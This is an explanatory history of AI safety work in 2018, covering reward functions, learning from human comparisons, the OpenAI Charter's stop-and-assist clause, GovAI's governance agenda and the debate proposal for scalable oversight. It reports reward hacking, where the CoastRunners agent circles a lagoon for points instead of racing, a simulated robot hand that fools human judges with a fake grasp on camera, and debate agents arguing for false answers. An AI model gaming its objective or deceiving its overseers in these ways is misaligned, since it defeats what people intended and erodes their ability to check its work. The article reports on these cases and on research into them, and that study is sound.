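# AI Safety in 2018: the Alignment Forum, the OpenAI Charter and GovAI

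## The field at the start of 2018

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its technical researchers look for ways to build systems that stay predictable and controllable as they become more capable. Others work on AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, institutions and laws that shape how people build and use AI. The first organizations devoted to the subject appeared in the 2000s, and in 2018 one person could still count the field's full-time researchers by hand. That year its members produced much of what later work built on: a charter for the company OpenAI, a center for AI governance at Oxford, three proposals for training AI on tasks that people cannot judge without help, an online forum for technical research, and a policy of secrecy at one of the field's oldest institutes.

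Most of these people focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Their central technical problem was alignment, or making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. They distinguished their work from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer.

### Reward functions and a boat race

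Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, training shifts the agent's behavior toward whatever collects the most reward. Someone has to supply the rule that assigns the reward, which is called the reward function. In a video game, the score often works as the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for a robot that should scramble an egg, since the function would have to refer to readings from the robot's sensors.

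Even a game's score can be a poor measure of what a player is meant to achieve. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough and trained an agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, yet its average score was 20 percent above that of human players.

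Researchers use the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" for scoring well on the stated objective without doing what was intended. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) still opened with the boat. The learning algorithm had worked correctly, but the task it was given differed from the one the researchers had in mind. A stronger algorithm would not close that gap and might find more ways to exploit it. In 2016, the claim that the same thing would happen with higher stakes was an extrapolation from a harmless case, and Clark and Amodei presented it as one. They reasoned that designers often cannot write down exactly what they want and instead use a proxy they can measure.

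They suggested several remedies. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. It could learn the usual goal of such games from many similar ones, though it might then apply a wrong lesson in a new setting. Or people could watch the agent and tell it how well it was doing.

### Learning from human comparisons

The most important experiment in the field before 2018 tested the last of these remedies. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and the London laboratory DeepMind set out to train agents without a written reward function. Having a person score every action was impractical, because such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So the team trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer, and the agent learned from those predictions.

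Three processes ran side by side. The agent acted in its environment and adjusted its behavior to collect as much predicted reward as it could. The software cut pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from recordings of that behavior and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, called it a tie, or declined to compare them. The reward model was then adjusted to fit all the choices so far. To connect rewards with choices, the team assumed that a person is more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total reward:

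$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Here R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the first and second clips. If they are 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that the person picks the first clip. Chess ratings work in the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. The team also allowed for a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

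On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward function. Results were less consistent on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. Each result with real human feedback came from a single training run, so the exact performance differences are weak evidence.

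The more persuasive demonstration was a task that had no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips, and the result was less elegant. DeepMind (2017) reported that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was enough in some cases. People had to comment on less than 1 percent of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing.

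People had to keep giving feedback throughout training, however. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agent drifted into behavior that the comparisons didn't cover. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

Another failure pointed to a deeper limit, which was that the human judges could be fooled. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts on video. The hand learned to place itself in front of the object, as seen from the camera, which looked like a grasp on the video. OpenAI's researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the judges see depth.

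The fix worked because somebody could see that the grasp was fake. A reward model learns what people approve of, which matches what they want only if they can tell good behavior from bad. If they cannot tell at all, their choices are close to random and carry no useful information. It is worse if an impressive-looking failure consistently fools them, because the reward model then learns to reward the failure, and collecting more comparisons only reinforces the error. The 10 percent allowance for random mistakes does not help, because these mistakes are systematic. People can easily judge a backflip, but they would struggle to judge a long computer program with a subtle security flaw or an economic plan whose effects take ten years to appear. Supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge without help later became known as scalable oversight, and the three training proposals of 2018 (debate,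 iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling) were all attempts at it.

### Four organizations

**OpenAI** was a nonprofit in San Francisco that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded in December 2015. It did both capabilities and safety research, with the stated goal of making sure that powerful AI benefits all of humanity. On February 20, 2018, OpenAI announced that Musk would leave its board. *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) reported that OpenAI cited a possible conflict with the growing AI work at Musk's car company, Tesla. Years later, while fighting Musk in court, OpenAI also claimed that he had demanded majority ownership and full control of a planned for-profit arm in 2017, and that it had refused. OpenAI set up a capped-profit company in March 2019.

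**DeepMind**, which Google had bought in 2014, was among the strongest AI laboratories in the world. Its safety team was tiny compared with the rest of the company, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers at the end of 2016. DeepMind researchers Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and co-founder Shane Legg worked on the comparison experiments.

**The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)**, in Berkeley, California, was the oldest of the four. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, at first to build a friendly, self-improving AI. By 2018 it worked mainly on the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making, because it expected that most AGI designs could not be aligned later without years of delay (MIRI, 2017).

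**The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)** was founded at the University of Oxford in 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed it, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) had brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience. FHI studied large questions about humanity's future, including how governments and companies should handle AI, and in 2018 it became home to the Center for the Governance of AI.

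### People and money

The best headcount for the year comes from an online discussion, *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*. One participant had counted 37 researchers with a safety focus in September 2018, excluding those at MIRI. Most of the 37 focused on AGI and had at least a doctorate or the equivalent. Another 38 researchers worked on safety part-time. A second participant estimated that 10,000 people worked on capabilities, and would have been surprised to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Taken at face value, these figures give roughly one full-time safety researcher for every 200 people working on capabilities, though only the rough scale of that ratio is meaningful.

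Spending is harder to estimate. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives totals of $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Its author forecast $10.5 million for 2017 but called this a very loose guess. The totals include only organizations that explicitly worked on the risks of highly advanced AI. They also somewhat overstate growth, because the author assumed that a researcher in industry cost $300,000 a year. Estimated spending therefore rose whenever someone left a nonprofit for DeepMind or OpenAI, even if they kept doing the same work.

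Budgets for 2018 suggest a similar order of magnitude. MIRI expected to spend $2.8 million if its hiring went well, up from about $1.9 million the year before. Open Philanthropy, then the field's biggest funder, gave FHI $13.4 million over three years, largely for AI safety. It had also granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, though OpenAI did much besides safety.

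*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical work. The estimate is based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published output, and several readers thought it was too low. Compared with the 2018 count, it implies that technical safety research grew about tenfold in seven years.

### Reasons for hurry

AI was improving quickly in 2018, and some researchers feared that safety work would come too late. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the best system for recognizing objects in images in 2012 was right about 85 percent of the time on a standard test. By 2017 the best system was right about 98 percent of the time, more often than people who tried the same task.

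The most striking results came from games. DeepMind's AlphaZero, unveiled in December 2017, mastered the board game Go within hours without studying any human games. Clark described OpenAI's system for Dota 2, a fast and complicated video game, as able to beat human champions, though it did so one against one and the full game is played by teams of five. Both games have a clear winner, which provides a ready-made reward function. The results showed how far reinforcement learning could go once the objective was settled, but not how to settle it in other settings.

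OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published on May 16, 2018, estimated the growth of one cause of the progress, the computation used in the largest training runs. That amount had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months (the original version gave 3.5). At the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, it would have grown sevenfold. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the arithmetic operations in training. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and running time and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is precise enough to show a trend this steep.

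In the post, they traced the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. The largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so they saw room for several more years of growth. They argued that even a reasonable chance of this made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use right away. Carey (2018) called the pace "astoundingly fast" in *Interpreting AI compute trends*.

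The estimate covered only computation, one input to progress, and only well-known results that had used a lot of it. An appendix listed important work that had used little computation, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models. That work had needed only about 16 times the computation of the 2012 system at the start of the trend. The post held up fairly well as a forecast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about half the rate that OpenAI had measured.

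### Dates in 2018

- **February 20:** OpenAI announces that Elon Musk will leave its board.
- **February 20:** Researchers from FHI, OpenAI and other institutions publish *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and hostile states could use AI.
- **April 9:** OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- **April:** Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley, starts the weekly Alignment Newsletter.
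- **April 18:** Jack Clark presents the Charter to Congress with his testimony.
- **May:** OpenAI researchers propose training AI systems through debate.
- **May 16:** OpenAI publishes its estimate of the growth in training compute.
- **August:** Allan Dafoe of the Center for the Governance of AI publishes a research agenda for the field.
- **October:** OpenAI researchers publish their first experiments with iterated amplification.
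- **October:** The Alignment Forum opens.
- **November:** DeepMind's safety team sets out its research agenda on reward modeling.
- **November:** MIRI announces that it will keep most of its new results to itself.

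## The OpenAI Charter and the Center for the Governance of AI

Many people in AI safety feared that developers would race each other to AGI. A developer that takes time to work carefully may lose such a race to one that doesn't. In 2018 OpenAI responded by publicly promising to stop competing under certain conditions, and researchers at Oxford began to study these races and other political problems of advanced AI.

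### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI published its one-page Charter on April 9, 2018. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is narrower than the usual meaning, because the systems must work largely on their own and must beat people rather than match them. OpenAI did not explain how to measure this, leaving open, for example, whether physical work counts and whether a system has to be cheaper than the people it replaces. OpenAI said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build it safely.

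Four principles followed. Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It said its primary fiduciary duty (the kind a trustee has to a beneficiary) was to humanity. It expected to need a lot of money, and promised to minimize conflicts of interest that could interfere with benefiting everyone. Under "long-term safety", it committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to persuading other developers to use it.

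"Technical leadership" meant staying at the cutting edge of capabilities, since OpenAI thought advocating for safety and good policy alone would not be enough. Under "cooperative orientation", it promised to work with other institutions and share its research. OpenAI published most of its work at the time but expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had raised these concerns in February, and MIRI took them much further in November.

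The principles of safety and technical leadership are in tension, because a laboratory at the cutting edge gives its rivals a reason to hurry. OpenAI wrote that it feared a race in the late stages of development, with no time for adequate precautions. It addressed this with the stop-and-assist clause, which set a point at which it would stop competing.

OpenAI said the Charter came out of two years of work on its strategy, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organization. In The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that OpenAI's capabilities, safety and policy teams had each contributed, and that OpenAI had worked with other institutions, which he did not name, to check that the principles felt right to them too.

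Some safety researchers welcomed the clause as a sign that leading developers might cooperate. The Next Web covered the Charter mainly as news that OpenAI was "all-in on AGI", and described its nonprofit status as reassuring, though that status soon became more complicated. The article also made the clause sound much broader than it was by reporting that OpenAI would stop its research if another company seemed to be on the verge of AGI.

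### The stop-and-assist clause

To qualify for OpenAI's help, a rival project must be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". OpenAI defined neither term and named no outside judge, so in practice it would decide for itself which projects qualified. It could reject a rival over a disagreement about politics or business, and describe the disagreement as one about values. The clause also doesn't commit OpenAI to stop racing a reckless rival. This is defensible, since helping a reckless project could make a disaster more likely, but it means the promise doesn't address the most dangerous kind of race.

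The rival must also come close to building AGI before OpenAI does. As an example of when the clause might typically apply, OpenAI described a rival with "a better-than-even chance" of succeeding within two years. Someone would have to estimate that chance, and the rival would hold most of the relevant evidence. On the most natural reading, the clause would not apply if OpenAI thought it was equally close, because the rival would not be ahead. Two laboratories that had made the same promise could each believe they were slightly ahead, and both would keep going.

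Once the conditions are met, OpenAI must "stop competing with and start assisting" the other project. That could mean anything from canceling a training run to handing over staff, computers and unpublished research. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, which the other project would have to accept. OpenAI didn't address what would happen if the project refused help, or if it became less careful after OpenAI stopped competing.

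### An illustration with two developers

A small example with made-up numbers shows what the promise could achieve. Two equally capable developers are trying to build AGI, and each chooses to take care or to hurry. If both take care, the risk of disaster is 10 percent. It is 30 percent if one hurries and 50 percent if both do. A developer that hurries alone has an 80 percent chance of finishing first, and otherwise the odds are even. Multiplying the chance of finishing first by the chance of avoiding disaster gives each developer's chance of a safe success:

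| Choices | Risk of disaster | Your safe success | Your rival's safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 10% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Only you hurry | 30% | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Only your rival hurries | 30% | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Both hurry | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose you care only about your own safe success. Hurrying gives you 0.56 instead of 0.45 if your rival takes care, and 0.25 instead of 0.14 if your rival hurries. Hurrying is better for you in both cases, and your rival can reason the same way. So you both hurry and get 0.25 each, although you could have had 0.45 each by taking care.

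Now suppose you value a rival's safe success as much as your own. Then only the chance of avoiding disaster matters. Taking care raises that chance from 0.7 to 0.9 if your rival also takes care, and from 0.5 to 0.7 if your rival hurries. OpenAI professed this attitude in the Charter. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure, quotes the remark.

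You don't need to be fully impartial. Let *w* be the value you put on your rival's safe success, where your own is worth 1. If your rival takes care, you should too when

$$0.45 + 0.45w > 0.56 + 0.14w$$

which is true when *w* is above about 0.35. The threshold is the same if your rival hurries. So a developer should take care once it values its rival's success about a third as much as its own. This helps to explain why OpenAI limited its promise to value-aligned projects, whose success it would have reason to value.

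The example does not show that the promise is credible, because a selfish developer also gains from looking trustworthy. A rival that values the selfish developer's success will take care, and the selfish developer can then hurry alone and get 0.56 instead of 0.25. Rivals therefore need some evidence beyond the promise.

### The Charter after 2018

Some evidence suggests that the Charter mattered inside OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at its office for MIT Technology Review. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), she found that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they followed the Charter, but also that what it professed in public differed from how it worked in private. The pay policy does not show whether the company would give up a race.

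The definition of AGI gained financial importance in 2019, when OpenAI began a partnership with Microsoft under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies handled this condition. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is easier to check than the Charter's definition, but it measures profit rather than capability. A product could earn $100 billion without outperforming people at most work, and a system that did outperform them might earn less if competition drove prices down.

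In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technological progress, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The Charter's definition of AGI had not changed.

When OpenAI restructured its business in 2025, it quoted the Charter's mission statement in a May letter to California's attorney general (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement they signed in October requires OpenAI's new for-profit company to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission (California Attorney General, 2025). Not For Private Gain counted the stop-and-assist commitment among the things that survived the restructuring. The summary of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, called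 the commitment binding.

That is probably too strong. OpenAI did tell a regulator that it would use these principles, which could help the regulator if OpenAI openly ignored them. But the agreement contains no test for when the clause applies. It requires OpenAI to give 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, such as a change to the company's legal mission, but not changes to the Charter.

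On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman did not mention the Charter or repeat the promise to stop and assist, but he did expect periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June with the clause intact, so OpenAI had stopped emphasizing the promise but had not withdrawn it. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, even though it now competes closely with Anthropic, a laboratory that former OpenAI employees founded with a stated focus on safety.

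### A center for AI governance

OpenAI's Charter could not settle how governments and other developers would behave. The Center for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, brought together people at FHI who were working on that wider problem. Its director, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, had previously studied the causes of war and peace. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said the group had grown out of FHI's earlier work on advanced AI and had almost a dozen members. He thought the study of AI strategy was about two years behind technical safety, partly because AI researchers had noticed the problem before social scientists.

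In its 2018 annual report, GovAI reported having five full-time researchers, a network of affiliates and two new project managers who together filled one and a half posts. It had changed its name from the Governance of AI Program to signal its growth. Its funders included Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The largest grant, from Open Philanthropy, went to FHI as a whole. GovAI itself received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute and worked with the researcher Baobao Zhang on another grant of $250,000.

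In *Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2018 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, Dafoe said regulation was only a very small part of governance. He explained the need for governance in terms of externalities, which are effects on people outside a transaction, such as pollution. When the effects are local, towns can try different rules and learn from each other. Most of AI's externalities seemed international to him, so countries would have to agree on rules and would have less room for trial and error.

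### Dafoe's research agenda

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), GovAI's main statement of what the field should study, appeared on August 27, 2018. It laid out questions for researchers over about 50 pages, concentrating on extreme risks. Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI that does not share human values, and competition that gradually forces everyone to sacrifice what they care about.

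Dafoe divided the field into three parts and compared them to the problems of building a new city. The technical landscape, like the price and strength of steel, determines what can be built. It covers what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe. One question was how well outside inspectors could judge an AI system's safety without learning the developer's secrets. AI politics covers the competing interests of companies, governments and the public, which resemble those of a city's developers and residents. Dafoe asked when a state would be likely to take control of AI research or close it off. Ideal governance, which corresponds to the city's master plan, concerns what people would build if they could cooperate. One question was which institutions could assure powerful countries and companies that a global arrangement would respect their interests. Dafoe acknowledged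 that this part was the least developed.

His account of racing fits the two-developer example. He defined a technology race as a contest with large gains from being ahead, which gives competitors strong incentives to give up safety, transparency and other values for speed. He found it plausible that races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but asked whether this was always true. He cited an economic model in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart. If close races are worse, a leader might reduce the danger by keeping its research secret, but secrecy is hard to combine with openness and sharing.

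Dafoe also considered how to avoid or end a race. He expected cooperation to be more likely when the parties see a strong shared interest, trust each other, agree on what compliance means and can verify it quickly, and when being cheated does little damage and cheating brings little gain. To him, AI looked worse than other fields on all of these conditions except shared interest and trust. He hoped that fear of catastrophe would create the shared interest, and in 2018 he still considered relations between China and the West fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races.

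An outside body could help. The weakest version would only set safety standards. A stronger one could inspect developers and authorize sanctions, as international agencies do for trade and nuclear energy, or enforce the rules itself. The strongest would have a monopoly on the dangerous technology, an idea Dafoe took from failed American proposals of 1946 to put nuclear materials under international control.

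One criticism is that talk of a race can help start one. Dafoe cited a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the harm this framing can do, and he partly agreed. He told Wiblin and Harris that a country may begin to race merely because it believes others are racing. His example was Vladimir Putin's widely quoted remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which Putin made at a televised event about students' science projects, not as a statement of Russian policy. Yet Dafoe's agenda includes questions about how a leading team could keep its lead, and a government could read these as advice on winning. He could hardly have studied races without asking such questions, but the risk is real for a center that wanted to advise governments.

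Dafoe also chose not to rank the questions in his agenda, and advised researchers to follow their own strengths and interests. This was reasonable for a field with so few people, but it left them without a way to tell which answers would be needed first.

GovAI researcher Jeffrey Ding wrote *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report on the country's AI strategy. According to GovAI, Ding compared the strategy with China's earlier plans for science and technology, and examined how its policies affected the supply of hardware, data and skilled scientists. He also built an index of countries' potential in AI and used it to assess China's position. Such evidence is relevant to racing between countries, because governments that overestimate a rival may rush unnecessarily. Ding also published weekly translations of Chinese writing on AI, and co-wrote an article in *Foreign Affairs* that warned against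 treating AI as a contest only one country could win.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit, and Dafoe moved to DeepMind. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024. GovAI still publishes research on how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, and runs fellowships for people entering the field.

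### The 2026 proposal for shared limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders returned to the problem of racing. They proposed that all the leading laboratories agree on how capable their systems could become, instead of one laboratory stepping aside for another. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reported on the essay that Altman and Brockman published on November 30. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, wrote that laboratories would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

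A shared limit avoids some of the Charter's difficulties, since nobody has to decide which laboratory is ahead or whose values are good enough. It could also appeal to selfish developers, because in the two-developer example each gets 0.45 if both are careful and 0.25 if both hurry. But each could get 0.56 by secretly breaking the agreement, so developers would need a way to measure capability and check that others were complying.

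OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small differences in perplexity can correspond to large differences in ability.

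Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's figures but pointed out that each laboratory tests its models on its own private code, so their scores are not comparable. He also argued that the measure misses what happens after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan expected that a cap on pretraining alone would lead laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous.

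The Rupture Brief also noted that neither of OpenAI's essays included outside checks, whereas Kaplan raised the idea of placing evaluators inside the laboratories. Altman and Brockman did offer some evidence of good faith. They wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which hurt its competitive position. Such a pause is better evidence than a promise, but rivals had only OpenAI's word that it had happened.

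## Debate, iterated amplification and reward modeling

Promises and shared limits can give developers time to work carefully, but they still need a way to train systems whose work they cannot check. The robot hand's fake grasp had shown that human comparisons alone were not enough. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals that use AI systems to help the human supervisor.

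### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Two agents see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both agents can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. The debates are only for training, and afterwards the model can answer directly.

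The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a liar who faces an equally capable opponent will usually lose, and training will push both agents toward honesty. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold for some questions and judges but not others.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A complete comparison would be an enormous tree covering every destination, every point in its favor and every objection. The debate follows a single path through that tree, which can be enough if both agents play well, because each picks the most damaging reply. If Bob doesn't contest a point,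 he probably has no good answer to it. Similarly, a beginner who can't evaluate a professional's moves in Go can still count the score at the end and see who won.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate can expose a lie. Suppose Alice says there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are really 6. She must say how many are in each half. The true counts are 4 from 0 to 7 and 2 from 8 to 15, so she has to lie about at least one half. She claims 4 and 3, and Bob points to the second half. Alice then claims one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15, though each range really contains one. Bob points to 12–15. She claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob points to 14–15. Alice has to name a prime there and picks 15, which the judge can see is not prime because it is 3 times 5.

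The judge only had to add small numbers and check one candidate. Each further halving doubles the range a debate can cover, so 100 halvings cover about 10³⁰ numbers, far too many to check one by one. If Alice tells the truth from the start, Bob cannot point to a half where her claim is false.

Irving and colleagues generalized this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. An amount is "polynomial" if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and theorists treat such amounts as manageable. A judge with polynomial time who can only check a proposed solution can handle the class NP, which includes puzzles like sudoku. A judge who watches a perfectly played debate can handle the much larger class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Prime counting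 belongs to PSPACE because a computer could test the numbers one at a time and remember only the running total. In symbols, Alice wins on question *q* when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \ldots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

This means that Alice can open with a statement x₀ and, whatever Bob replies (x₁), answer with a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge *H* decides in her favor.

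The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who never makes a mistake, and Irving and colleagues called the theorem only an analogy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that even superhuman AI probably won't solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE problems, so theorists should ask what debaters can learn.

Bob must also be able to find the false half. With primes, he can count each half himself. On other questions, a liar could divide a claim into parts so difficult that Bob knows one is false but can't tell which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial remedy. Bob gives a probability for each part, and Alice must pick one and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. Bob can then express doubt without locating the error. Human time is less of an obstacle,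 at least in theory. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for essentially all of PSPACE, the amount of the transcript a judge must inspect grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, using the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They first trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognize a digit from 6 randomly chosen nonblank pixels, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, two programs saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a total of 6 pixels to the judge. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them. The judge then picked the more likely of the two digits.

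With 6 pixels, the honest program won on 88.9 percent of the images. The researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win only if the honest program beat every one. With 4 pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. In these tests, the liar had to name its digit in advance. When the researchers dropped this rule, the honest program won only 74.4 percent of the time with 6 pixels and 59.7 percent with 4, so much of the benefit came from making the liar commit to one digit.

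These results show that an opponent's choice of evidence can help a weak judge. But the judge was an image classifier, with no prior opinions about the case and no verbal arguments to misunderstand. The debaters also chose pixels by searching through thousands of possible continuations, with full access to the judge, rather than by learning to debate. Irving and colleagues tried a version with people too, though only informally. The players argued over whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie.

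### Human judges

Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may need to rebut it with premises that both agents know to be true but the judge rejects. The researchers suggested using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or training people to judge. A 2019 follow-up, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, called on psychologists, economists and others to study the human side of the problem.

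Early experiments with short debates did not help judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more success with longer ones. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued over questions about a science fiction story that the judge hadn't read, and could quote short passages from it. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Some of the gain probably came from the quotations, since later experiments found smaller benefits when judges could see all the evidence.

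Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested the worry about prior beliefs directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, recruited judges so that about half started with a false belief, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. Debate raised individual human judges' accuracy in choosing between two statements from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, so they were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time. A single adviser brought no improvement. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, which supports the 2018 suggestion to use more than one judge.

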